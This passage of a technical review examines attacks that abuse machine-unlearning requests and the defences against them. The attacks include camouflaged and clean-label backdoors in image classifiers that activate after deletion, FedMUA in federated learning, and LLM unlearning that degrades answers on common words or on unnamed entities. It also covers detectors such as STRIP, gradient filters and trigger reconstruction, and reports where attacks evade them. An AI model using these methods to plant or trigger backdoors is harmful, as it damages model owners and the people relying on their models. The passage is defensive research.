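The attack thus lowered accuracy by about three points more than a random deletion did. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error at about 85% accuracy is roughly 0.4 points, so a defender could measure a three-point difference. But honest requests also vary in their effect on accuracy, and the published figures are averages over three runs with no measure of spread. With sharded retraining, the total loss was under 0.6 points.

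Zhao and colleagues also tested STRIP, the output-based test mentioned earlier. It blends an input with many clean images, calculates the entropy of the model's prediction for each blend, and flags inputs whose average entropy is unusually low. If the model gives a blend of an ordinary eczema photograph probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats. A strong trigger should keep the model confident in the attacker's class even after blending. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, for example, give an entropy of only 0.11 nats.

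This sign was missing for the clean-label attack. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images overlapped substantially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 before the deletion. After the deletion, they still overlapped on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet-10 the triggered images shifted towards higher entropy. The trigger is faint and differs from image to image, so blending may have destroyed it.

A defender could in principle also flag unusually high entropy, which might work on ImageNet-10. But the defender would have to know to look for it, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest it would not work everywhere. The STRIP test also used triggered images, which a defender gets only when the attacker submits them to the model. Zhao and colleagues did not run STRIP on the camouflage images named in the deletion request.

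### Informative data that passed the detectors

An earlier paper, *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), raised a similar concern about data with no trigger. It considers an attacker who contributes a few synthetic images, each carrying information from many ordinary ones. The paper calls these images informative benign data because they help training. Removing them with an approximate unlearning method then damages the model.

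On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed only 100 such images, or 0.2% of the training data. Removing them by gradient ascent left test accuracy at 69.79%, compared with 89.39% after removing normal images. With a method that subtracts the parameter updates recorded during training, the figures were 10.25% and 86.01%.

Ma and colleagues ran four passive detectors, which search training data for anomalies, and none caught any informative images. The same detectors caught between 57.5% and 100% of the samples from three ordinary backdoor attacks. The informative images had normal entropy under STRIP, one of the four detectors.

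These results are less alarming than they look. The detectors search for poisoned samples, and the informative images contain no backdoor, so the detectors were arguably right to pass them. Once the deletion was complete, the harm was also obvious from the outputs, since a few hundred labelled probes would reveal a loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a validation set after each deletion, and raising an alarm when a sample takes unusually high effort to unlearn. The accuracy check needs only outputs, but only whoever runs the unlearning can observe the effort.

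Exact retraining should avoid the damage altogether. Ma and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 model without the informative images, and it reached 89.72% accuracy, compared with 89.52% for the model trained with them. The remaining data is therefore enough to train a good model, and the accuracy loss after unlearning occurs because the approximate methods remove too much.

### Does a backdoor detector's failure count against other detectors?

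None of the three studies tested a detector that compares the outputs of the old and new models.

| Study | Defences tested | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* | Neural Cleanse, Cognitive Distillation, I-BAU | Training images or the model, for signs of a planted backdoor |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fine-pruning, STRIP | Neurons, and outputs on blended images from one model at a time |
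| Ma and colleagues | Four passive detectors, including STRIP, and one active detector | Training samples, for signs of poisoning |

These failures therefore don't show that a detector designed for unlearning would fail. Most of the tested defences rely on a feature of ordinary backdoors, such as a trigger that dominates the prediction or a close link to one class. Attackers can remove that feature and still leave a large difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues' detectors for unlearning requests also did fairly well against camouflage that established backdoor scanners missed.

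The reply is weaker when the forget set consists of unaltered images and the owner uses sharded retraining. In that case, clean accuracy hardly changes, and the requested images don't contain the trigger. A detector designed for unlearning might find subtler changes in confidence on ordinary images, but no one has shown that they exist. Without them, the detector would need some way to obtain inputs that contain the trigger. No detector can judge intent if a malicious request and an honest one have the same forget set.

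A defender could look for triggered inputs among live queries, because an attacker has to submit the trigger to use the backdoor. The skin company could send each incoming photograph to both the old and the new model and look for any on which the two disagree strongly. In Zhao and colleagues' results for sharded retraining on CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate rose by 80 percentage points, so the predicted label must have changed for at least 80% of triggered images. An outside defender could do the same comparison with access to the queries and both models.

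This comparison remains untested, and it would detect the attack only after the attacker had started using it. The comparison would also require the company to keep the old model, which is still influenced by the photographs the company agreed to delete.

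## How much do gradients, model internals or retraining add?

Unlike a reseller with only query access, the skin company can calculate gradients, inspect the network's internal activity and, if it still has the photographs, retrain. These methods can reveal or prevent harm that a check of output probabilities would miss. But they take more computation per request, and researchers have mostly tried them on different attacks.

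### What a gradient shows about a deletion

At the end of training, the gradients of all the training samples roughly cancel out. If they did not, another training step would still lower the average loss. Deleting a sample z takes its gradient out of the sum, and the parameters have to move to restore the balance. With N training samples, they move by about

Δθ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z)

where H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the average gradient changes as the parameters change. (Jasiorski and colleagues print a similar update with a minus sign, which would give the sample more weight instead of removing it.)

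A toy model with one parameter θ has loss (θ − a)²/2 on a number a. Training it on 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 sets θ to their mean, 5. The gradient for 10 is −5 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting 10 will move θ by −1, to 4. The actual new value is 3.75, the mean of the other four numbers. The gradient for 5 is zero, so the formula predicts no change, and deleting 5 does leave the mean at 5.

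The same reasoning predicts harm to other people's photographs. If z_t is a photograph from another customer, deleting z changes the loss on it by about

Δℓ(z_t) ≈ (1/N) ∇ℓ(θ; z_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z)

A positive value means the model gets worse on z_t. The company could calculate this value for all forty requested photographs before deleting any. Output probabilities alone aren't enough for the calculation because they provide only one factor of each gradient.

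Attackers can also use the formula to choose which samples to name in malicious requests, as in *FedMUA* (Jian Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On one graphics card, finding 100 influential samples took 16 seconds for shopping records, 26 seconds for MNIST and 63 seconds for CIFAR-10. A defender's calculation on similar networks should take about as long.

The estimate depends heavily on the settings, though. When Jasiorski and colleagues used it to carry out deletions on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 16% to 94%. The company would also have to guess which photographs the attacker wants to affect, just as a black-box defender has to guess the probe set.

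### Dropping samples with unusual gradients

A defender who filters on gradients doesn't have to guess the target. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention a defence that drops samples whose gradients differ from those of others in their class. Qian, Zhao and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2023), which predates the paper on attacks against confidence.

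The attack starts when a contributor asks the model's owner to correct some training images, perhaps claiming that they contain noise. The corrected images replace the originals in training and differ from them by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker wants the new model to misclassify one chosen image, for example a bird as a dog. For this to work, the average gradient of the corrected images has to resemble the gradient of the chosen image with the attacker's label. The corrected images' gradients should therefore look unusual for their own class.

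The filter has three steps:

1. Carry out the request, then calculate the gradient of every training sample on the new model.
2. In each class, pick a set number of medoids. These are central samples, chosen to keep the total distance from every sample to its nearest medoid as small as possible.
3. Unlearn the medoids that stand alone.

Suppose four samples have gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and the filter picks two medoids. The best choice is 1.1 and 5.0, with a total distance of 0.2. The sample at 5.0 represents only itself, so the filter removes it.

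Liu and colleagues list this defence among those that act before unlearning, but it needs the model that the request produces. To prevent the harm, an owner would have to run the defence on a copy of the model.

The table shows the smallest and largest requests in the tests. In the SISA tests, the attacker altered images in three of the five shards. Dogfish is a set of 1,800 training images. The first-order method and unrolling SGD are approximate methods that correct the model with a single gradient-based update.

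| Unlearning method and data | Share of training samples altered | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 4% | 52.5% | 0% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
| SISA, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| First-order, Dogfish | 4% | 65.0% | 0% | 88.6% | 82.7% |
| First-order, Dogfish | 10% | 100% | 0% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
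| Unrolling SGD, Dogfish | 4% | 62.5% | 0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Unrolling SGD, Dogfish | 10% | 100% | 0% | 74.9% | 82.6% |

In the settings between these, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time with the filter in place. The success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 attempts per setting. With no successes in 40 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the filter preserves accuracy. That holds for SISA and for the largest requests, but on Dogfish the filter lowered accuracy by between five and six percentage points when the request covered 4% or 6% of the samples, presumably because it also removed useful images. The results don't include a false alarm rate, so we can't tell how many honest samples the filter dropped. A patient with a rare form of psoriasis might well have photographs with isolated gradients, and the filter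 could remove them even though she never asked for a deletion.

The tests also don't cover ordinary deletion. Qian and colleagues note that their attack can be adapted to requests that remove whole samples, but a deleted sample leaves no corrected version in its class for the filter to find. The owner would need a different test, comparing the gradients of the requested photographs before deleting them. That test would probably do little against the attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, because unaltered images should have fairly ordinary gradients.

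Each request requires a gradient for every sample in the affected classes, a search for medoids and a second round of unlearning. Finding the best medoids exactly is intractable for large classes, so Qian and colleagues use a randomised search. With SISA, the second round meant training each attacked sub-model for another 200 epochs (passes through its data), as many as in the original training.

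### Scaling down large updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the server already receives parameter updates from every participant, so it can check their size with little extra computation. In *FedMUA*, the attackers are participants who ask to unlearn altered features of their own samples. They want the shared model to misclassify a particular person in another participant's data, for instance by giving a bank's customer a low credit rating.

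The attack succeeded on about nine in ten targets with two malicious participants and requests covering 0.3% of the data. The largest average drop in accuracy on other data was 0.8 percentage points, on CIFAR-10, so a defender who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

Chen and colleagues noticed that in the early training rounds the malicious participants generally sent larger updates than the others. Their defence measures the length, or norm, of each update and flags outliers using the interquartile range, the distance between the lower quartile Q1 and the upper quartile Q3. The usual rule flags a value g if

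g > Q3 + 1.5 (Q3 − Q1)

Suppose eight participants send updates with norms of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12. The quartiles are 2.5 and 4.5 and the limit is 7.5, so the rule flags only the 12. But Chen and colleagues write that any update above the upper quartile can count as malicious, which would flag the 5 as well. Taken literally, the upper-quartile criterion flags about a quarter of participants even when all are honest.

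The server multiplies a flagged update by a fixed number, such as 0.1, instead of rejecting it. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but the server still carries out an honest person's wrongly flagged deletion only weakly.

| Dataset | Attack success without defence | Attack success with updates scaled to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 91% | 35% |
| MNIST | 84% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 58% |

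Even with the defence, the attack therefore still worked on more than half of the CIFAR-10 targets. These tests also gave every participant similar data. If one participant were a clinic that treats mostly rare conditions, its honest updates might be unusually large too. An attacker who knows the rule could keep each update below the limit and spread the request over more participants.

Chen and colleagues say the defence requires little computation, which is plausible because the server only has to calculate one norm per update and compare the norms. They publish timings for the attack but not for the defence.

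### Searching the model for a backdoor

An owner with access to the weights can look for a trigger without having a triggered image. Trigger reconstruction takes each class c in turn and searches for a small patch that pushes any image into that class. It minimises

average of ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mt), c) + μ|m|

over a mask m, which determines the pixels to replace, and a pattern t, which supplies the new pixels. Here f is the model, x runs over clean images, |m| is the size of the mask, and μ sets how strongly the search favours small ones. A backdoor gives the search a shortcut. If nine classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is suspect. Neural Cleanse, one of the defences that the previous section mentioned, works this way. Liu and colleagues note that an owner can then use the reconstructed trigger in retraining to remove the backdoor.

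The skin classifier has only three classes, too few for the method to establish what patch size is normal. There may also be no single patch for it to find in the clean-label attack by Zhao and colleagues, because the trigger differs from image to image.

Representation-based detection examines the training data instead. The owner runs all the photographs with one label through the model and records the activity of a late layer, a list of numbers r(x) for each photograph x. If some photographs carry the label eczema only because an attacker planted them with a trigger, the model may represent them differently from real eczema. One common score is

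s(x) = (v · (r(x) − r̄))²

where r̄ is the average for the class and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. The owner inspects the photographs with the highest scores. This could identify the poison in the retain set, which the deletion request never names. Clean-label poison would be harder to find, because those images really do belong to the class whose label they carry.

Either kind of scan applies only to the model the owner scanned. The concealed backdoor by Alam and colleagues evaded three detection methods before the deletion and worked almost every time afterwards. A clean result at release therefore gives little assurance after a deletion, so the owner has to scan again.

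Repeating the scan takes a lot of computation. If trigger reconstruction takes 1,000 steps per class and uses 32 images per step, the owner must compute gradients for 320,000 images to scan ten classes, about as much work as 6.4 training epochs on CIFAR-10. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the total is 32 million images, or about 25 epochs on that dataset. Representation-based detection needs only one pass through the training data and no gradients, but the owner must still have that data. Scanning once per batch of requests would save computation, but a backdoor could then stay active until the next scan.

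### Retraining as a reference

Retraining can tell an owner whether a loss of accuracy comes from the missing data or from the unlearning method. If A is accuracy, then

A_before − A_after = (A_before − A_retrained) + (A_retrained − A_after)

The first bracket is the effect of not having the data, and the second is the error that the approximate update adds. The same split applies to the output probabilities on a single photograph, apart from random variation between training runs.

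Jasiorski and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison. They removed 25 images at a time by full retraining and by two approximate methods: Fisher unlearning, which adds noise to the parameters, and influence unlearning, which uses an estimate like the one at the start of this section. They averaged the results for the approximate methods over five runs.

| Images removed | Accuracy before | After retraining | After Fisher unlearning | After influence unlearning |
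|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 images of the digit 7 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 84.3% | 90.9% |
| MNIST, 25 images with the worst raw scores | 99.0% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 images of deer | 91.5% | 91.0% | 61.7% | 80.3% |
| AFHQ (animal faces), 25 images of wildlife | 99.3% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 91.3% |

In the second row, influence unlearning lowered accuracy by 88.1 percentage points. The missing images accounted for only 0.3 points of that drop, and the update caused the other 87.8.

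This split identifies a faulty update but not a malicious requester. When Jasiorski and colleagues used Fisher unlearning to remove a random 5% of the MNIST training images, accuracy dropped to 10.1%, no better than guessing. An owner who treated every large gap between the updated and retrained models as an attack would have wrongly flagged this random deletion as malicious.

Retraining a model to use as a reference is also slow. On CIFAR-10, full retraining took 1,539 seconds, about 14 times as long as the 111 seconds for an influence update with carefully chosen settings. An owner who has already retrained the model could simply deploy it, so using it as a reference makes more sense for occasional audits of the approximate method than for every request.

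### Retraining as the unlearning method

An owner who retrains for every request avoids the second bracket, and so prevents the damage caused by the altered images in *Unlearn and Burn* and by Ma and colleagues' informative images.

Training the updated model a little more on the retain set is a repair that takes less computation. In one of Jasiorski and colleagues' tests, a single epoch brought an MNIST model's accuracy from 84.4% back to 98.7%. The model that influence unlearning had reduced to 11.7% recovered less fully, reaching at most 92.7% after five epochs with some replacement images added.

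Neither full retraining nor this repair helps when the harm comes from data that stay behind. Liu and colleagues describe the training set in a camouflaged attack as clean data D_c, poison D_p and camouflage D_m. The attacker asks for the deletion of D_m, so

(D_c ∪ D_p ∪ D_m) without D_m = D_c ∪ D_p

A model retrained on D_c and D_p is an ordinary poisoned model, as in *Hidden Poison*. Extra training on the retain set would probably strengthen the backdoor, because that set includes the poison.

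Retraining fails for the same reason when it is used as a reference. If the updated model and the retrained model both contain the backdoor, their outputs are similar and the second bracket is close to zero. To remove the harm, the owner would have to find D_p and delete it too, which only the training-data scans described above are meant to do.

The results from Qian and colleagues fit this explanation. Although SISA is an exact method, every attempt against it succeeded when the attacker targeted all five shards and altered 8% of the training samples. The attacks succeeded because the owner retrained the sub-models on the altered images.

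Nor does retraining prevent the reconstruction attack in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*.

### Comparisons on the same attack

To measure what each kind of access adds, researchers would have to run an output-based detector, a gradient filter and a scan of the model's internals on the same malicious requests. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but a few studies include part of it.

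Zhang and colleagues ran their impurity score and two backdoor scanners on the same camouflaged models, but they used the score to detect camouflage samples and the scanners to detect a working backdoor. The two defences that Zhao and colleagues tested on their clean-label attack also differ in purpose, since fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor and STRIP is meant to flag triggered inputs.

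Chen and colleagues compared their defence, which scales down large updates, with two others on *FedMUA*. Adversarial training, which exposes the model to manipulated samples, still left an average attack success rate of 65% when 90% of the training samples were manipulated. FADngs, an anomaly detector that relies on learned representations, reduced attack success by only 20% on average. Scaling down large updates worked best, but none of the three defences used output probabilities alone. Chen and colleagues cite the attack by Qian and colleagues but state that no defence against malicious unlearning existed, and they did not test Qian's gradient filter.

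The sharpest contrast between gradients and outputs comes from *FUMA*, a Stanford student project by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, but it concerns a different problem and involved no malicious requests. The researchers tested whether someone with an unlearned language model can work out which question the owner made it forget. They made each of 101 versions of a seven-billion-parameter model unlearn one question and its answer, then tried to pick the forgotten question out of five.

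| Information used | Share of correct first guesses |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Loss on the question | 15–20% |
| Lowest loss over several generated answers | 21–23% |
| Size of the gradient | 35–41% |
| Ratio of gradient sizes in added and original layers | 99% |

The last method depends on how the owner did the unlearning. The owner had changed only small added layers, not the original weights, so comparing the two sets of layers revealed the forgotten question. Guesses based on gradient size alone were right only about twice as often as random guesses. Mou and colleagues gave the guesser only the new model, so a defender who can compare old and new outputs has more information than their loss-based methods used.

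These methods can't be ranked by comparing results from separate papers. The gradient filter reduced attack success to 5% or less and the federated defence to between 15% and 58%, but the first was tested on requests covering 4% to 10% of the training samples and the second on requests covering only 0.3%. Qian and colleagues counted a success when the chosen image received the attacker's label, while Chen and colleagues counted any misclassification of the target. Neither measure can be converted into the AUROC values for output-based detectors, because AUROC measures how well a score separates samples, not how much harm attacks still cause.

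| Access | Signal | Attacks covered | Cost per request | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Uncertainty on the requested samples, sub-model disagreement or output shift | Camouflage with conflicting labels; possibly attacks that change probed outputs | A few queries per image; benign comparison deletions for a calibrated output shift | Zhang and colleagues: average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 before deletion; no test of the output shift on malicious requests |
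| Gradients of training samples | Gradient unlike others in the class | Requests that alter training samples | Gradients for whole classes and a second round of unlearning | Qian and colleagues: success cut from 52.5–100% to 0–5% |
| Participants' updates in federated learning | Unusually large norm | Requests to unlearn altered features | One norm per update | Chen and colleagues: success cut from 84–93% to 15–58% |
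| Weights and internal activity | Small reconstructed trigger, or training samples with unusual representations | Backdoors that are active when the owner scans | A search for every class or a pass through the training data, repeated after deletions | No direct test of repeated scans; Alam and colleagues show that a scan before deletion can miss the backdoor |
| Retraining as a reference | Gap between the updated and retrained models | Harm from a faulty approximate update, whoever caused it | A full training run in addition to the update | Jasiorski and colleagues: 98.7% accuracy after retraining, 10.9% after influence unlearning |
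| Retraining as the unlearning method | None, because it prevents harm without detecting it | Harm from approximate updates, but not from poison or altered samples that stay in the data | A full training run, or less with SISA | The same comparison; in *UBA-Inf*, the trigger still worked on every image after retraining |

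## Do the same signals work for language models?

Suppose the skin company also runs a chatbot, a language model that answers patients' questions. People can ask the company to make the chatbot forget something, as they can with the classifier. The defender's task stays the same, but a language model's outputs are harder to compare, and the request may contain no training data.

### Confidence in a whole answer

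The classifier returns three probabilities for each photograph. A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and does so again for each token of its answer. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for a long answer, so researchers usually report the average loss per token, as Gulati and Wunder did. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.34. If unlearning cuts the last probability to 0.01, the average rises to 1.64. In a 100-token answer, the same cut at one token raises the average by only 0.04. A defender should therefore also check the largest drop in probability at any single token, because that token may be the name of a drug.

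The old and new models have to be scored on the same text. If each generates its own answer, the texts diverge at the first different token, and later probabilities are no longer comparable. The defender can save the old model's answer and measure its probability under the new model, but only if the service scores text that the user supplies. Even then, a lower probability may just mean that the new model is more likely to generate "a long-term skin disease" than "a chronic skin condition".

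Researchers make different assumptions about what users receive. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) allows for completions or per-token logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes a closed model that returns only responses. A defender who receives only text can ask the same question many times and count the answers. With a hundred samples, the defender can estimate a probability of 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, but can't show that an answer's probability has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. The defender can also have another model grade the answers, but this misses any change too small to alter a grade.

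### Requests without training records

A person who wants a language model to forget a document may not have the exact text it was trained on. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning still works when the forget text has some tokens hidden, has been rewritten by a language model, or carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. Unlearning worked about as well as with the original text, and hiding tokens had little effect until more than about 30% of them were hidden.

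The result is good news for honest requesters, but it means the company should accept rewritten text as it accepts a recompressed photograph, so a membership check is of little use. The requester also chooses the wording, which an attacker can exploit. Wang and colleagues studied ordinary noise and did not test malicious text.

### How strong is the trace of unlearning?

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a response came from an original language model or from a version that had undergone unlearning. They used four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The forget set came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity.

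They compared two unlearning methods. RMU changes the model's internal activity h(x) on a forget text x by minimising

‖h(x) − c·v‖²

where v is a fixed random vector and c sets its size. The model then has little meaningful information about x to work with. NPO lowers the probability of the forget-set answers. If r is the new model's probability for an answer divided by the original model's, NPO minimises

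(2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

which falls towards zero as r does. The constant β controls how quickly the pressure fades.

Each classifier was trained on responses to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The researchers then tested it on responses to 355 new questions from each set and to everyday prompts from a collection called UltraChat. One kind of classifier took only the text as input, and the other took the pre-logit activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its token scores. The table gives the accuracy for RMU. Guessing would be right half the time.

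| Model | Text, WMDP | Text, MMLU | Text, UltraChat | Activations, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 98.6–99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.4–100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 98.3–99.2% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.9–100% |

With NPO, the text alone gave at least 98.9% accuracy in every test, including those on unrelated prompts. This was partly because NPO had damaged the models. Yi-34B's score on MMLU fell from 72.4% to 41.5%, and it answered some unrelated questions with gibberish. RMU never lowered the MMLU score by more than four percentage points.

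Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. It was easiest to detect in Yi-34B, the largest of the four they tested, but the models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. When the prompts were unrelated to the unlearned material, the text classifier did slightly better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama than on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

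These results show that a benign deletion can change answers to questions unrelated to the forget set, so a shift on unrelated prompts is weak evidence of malice on its own. They don't show that an attack can be detected, because every deletion in the study was benign and the skin company already knows that it has carried out a deletion.

The gap between text and activations also shows how much a reseller may miss. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly found that unlearning methods suppressed sensitive outputs while the knowledge remained in the models' hidden representations. Token probabilities carry more information than text and less than activations, so a defender who has them should perform better than one with only text and worse than one with activations.

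A defender who sees only text can partly compensate by asking more questions. If a classifier is right about 65% of responses, whichever model wrote them, a majority vote over 101 independent responses is right about 99.9% of the time. More questions would hardly help on Zephyr-7B, where the accuracy on everyday prompts was 50.1%.

The classifiers could also fail on prompts or models that weren't in their training data. Those trained only on responses to WMDP questions were right 52% to 61% of the time on unrelated prompts. One trained on Llama's activations was close to guessing on the other three models, although classifiers trained on those models transferred better, with accuracies between 75% and 99%. A detector trained on known attacks could also fail whenever the company changed its model.

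Chen, Pal and colleagues found that unlearning changed the entropy of token probabilities and the share of probability on the most likely tokens, more so on forgotten topics than on others. Using these and similar measures, they could tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a prompt concerned a forgotten topic, on an even mix of prompts about forgotten and other topics. A defender might use the same measures to look for topics that the model forgot even though nobody asked it to.

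### Common words that trigger failures

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning request that harms ordinary users. The text in the request contains certain everyday words unusually often, so unlearning links those words to forgetting, and the model fails on harmless prompts that contain them. Promptfoo's catalogue entry, *Stealthy Unlearning Degradation*, gives "please" and "then" as examples and lists Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 as the models tested. An affected model may respond with nonsense or with a statement that it doesn't know the answer.

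This attack should be comparatively easy to see from outputs. If a quarter of ordinary prompts contain an affected word, 11 random prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one. Pairs of prompts would help identify the cause. The defender could ask "What is eczema?" and "Please, what is eczema?" before and after the deletion, then calculate

D = (rise in loss with the word) − (rise in loss without it)

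If the loss on the correct answer rises by 2.0 with "please" and by 0.3 without it, D is 1.7. General damage from unlearning raises both losses, so it largely cancels out. The defender can choose which words to test by comparing word counts in the request with those in ordinary text.

An honest request could also repeat a common word, for instance if it consists of letters that all begin with the same phrase. Promptfoo recommends checking token frequencies but reports no test of how well this works. The defence that Ren and colleagues evaluated adds a term to the unlearning objective that confines forgetting to the intended subject, rather than recognising bad requests.

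### Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a deletion can make such a model give a wrong answer with reasoning that supports it. In one example, the model calls a negative film review positive and quotes the review as evidence.

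The attacker either names genuine training records or submits altered ones. In each test, the researchers chose 20 inputs that the model had answered correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the new answer was wrong and another language model judged the reasoning consistent with that answer. When the request covered 5% of the training data, the attacker's altered records succeeded about three times as often as randomly altered ones.

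Confidence in the final answer could mislead a defender here. If r is the written reasoning, then

P(answer | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(answer | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. Once it has written several sentences arguing that a review is positive, it may answer "positive" with a probability of 0.99. The old model may have been just as sure of "negative" after writing the opposite argument. The attack has changed P(r | x), so the defender should sample several complete responses from each model and compare how often each answer occurs.

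Finding the right inputs to test is harder because the attack targets only 20 reviews. A random sample would probably miss them, though the model's outputs on similar reviews might also change.

A second version of the attack degrades the model's reasoning while leaving its answers correct. In one test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reasoning's overlap with the reference text fell by 40% when the request covered 2% of the training data and by 70% when it covered 10%. A defender who checked only the answers would miss this. They would have to compare the reasoning itself, which is impossible if the service hides it.

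Chen, Zhao and colleagues say their attacks are hard to detect, but they did not test a detector. Their consistency check looks at one response at a time, as a human reviewer might, and does not compare it with the old model's response. That comparison also needs a benign baseline, because a random deletion can lower scores too. In their tests on ordinary language models, the attack with RMU lowered Mistral-7B's score on the targeted questions by almost 100%, while a random deletion lowered it by about 38%.

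### Damage to something the request never names

An unlearning request for a language model may consist only of names. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, the attacker asks a provider to make its model forget several people, products or other entities, and the model loses its knowledge of something else. This can happen because a model's internal representations of different entities may overlap, so an update aimed at one also changes the other. After such requests, a Llama model described Australia as a science fiction film and death as a video game.

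The paper graded answers 0, 0.5 or 1 for correctness. In the worst case, the average score fell from 0.850 to 0.281 for targeted terms about social groups and from 0.743 to 0.650 for unrelated entities. Across all the main tests, the targets' scores fell by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.052 after a request to unlearn the same number of random entities. An attacker without access to the model could choose the names using a related model. Choosing them with a smaller model from the same family still lowered the targets' scores by 0.090 to 0.168.

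A defender would see the harm only by asking about the damaged entity, which is hard to identify from the request. The requested and damaged names have almost no spelling in common, and their meanings are only moderately similar. Probing near the forget set, which helps against some attacks on classifiers, is therefore unlikely to be enough. The defender needs a list of entities worth protecting and has to ask the model about each one.

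The paper tested such a check on Llama after unlearning with NPO. The check flagged a protected entity if the score for an answer fell by at least 0.3, to 0.5 or lower. The table shows the share of at-risk targets that were flagged. A target was at risk if its internal representations overlapped with those of the entities in the unlearning request.

| Targets | Number at risk | Flagged by one question | Flagged by any of three questions |
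|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical terms | 194 | 70.1% | 91.8% |
| Social groups | 61 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 267 | 64.8% | 81.6% |

The paper overstates its case when it treats the unflagged targets as evidence that checking outputs is not enough. Every target had scored at least 0.5 on each question beforehand, so a lower grade on any one answer is enough to flag it. An unflagged target therefore had no answer whose grade fell. It may have lost knowledge that the three questions didn't cover, or it may have suffered no harm. The paper itself says that overlap does not prove damage.

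A bigger gap is that the paper gives no false alarm rate. The average loss of 0.052 after random requests implies that at least 5% of answers about the targets got a lower grade. With 1,000 protected entities and one question about each, an honest request could therefore raise 50 or more false alarms.

Token probabilities might show damage that the grades miss. The paper measured the average loss on the old model's answers but did not use it for detection. For Llama with NPO, the loss was 39.2 on the targeted social groups and 1.2 on unrelated entities. The difference could be small for Qwen, where gradient ascent gave a loss of 2.5 on targeted general facts and 1.9 on unrelated entities. These are averages, so they don't show how well the loss would separate individual entities.

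The paper's own defence looks for overlapping representations inside the model before unlearning, then retrains the model to restore the entities at risk. For the social groups, it raised the targets' score from 0.314 to 0.751, while the score for the entities the model was meant to forget rose from 0.367 to 0.460. A repair guided by outputs raised the targets' score to 0.705 but the forgotten entities' score to 0.625, which undid much more of the deletion. The two repairs used different training methods, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to internal access alone.

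### Letting the provider write the forget set

A provider can avoid some malicious requests by refusing to accept text. In MAGE, a system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Anchors to Supervision*, the requester submits only a name or a short description. The provider then finds out what its own model knows:

1. It asks the model about the target ten times and keeps the people, works and events that come up often enough. Something that appears in four of the ten answers scores 0.4.
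2. It asks about these items in turn and records which ones lead to which others.
3. It turns the strongest links into questions and answers for the model to forget, and writes a second set about neighbouring subjects for the model to keep.

This prevents an attacker from loading the forget text with common words or submitting altered records. It also makes a request easier to check, because a reviewer assesses one name instead of many documents. Li and colleagues argue for these security benefits, but their main experiments measure forgetting and side effects and do not include malicious requests.

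Unlearning can have large side effects. In tests on famous people, unlearning with NPO and MAGE's forget set lowered the score for the targeted knowledge from 0.678 to 0.330, but it also lowered the score for neighbouring knowledge from 0.690 to 0.404. With the benchmark's own forget set, written from Wikipedia pages, the two scores fell only to 0.640 and 0.651, so MAGE's set made the model forget more of both kinds of knowledge. With gradient ascent, the neighbouring score was almost the same for both forget sets.

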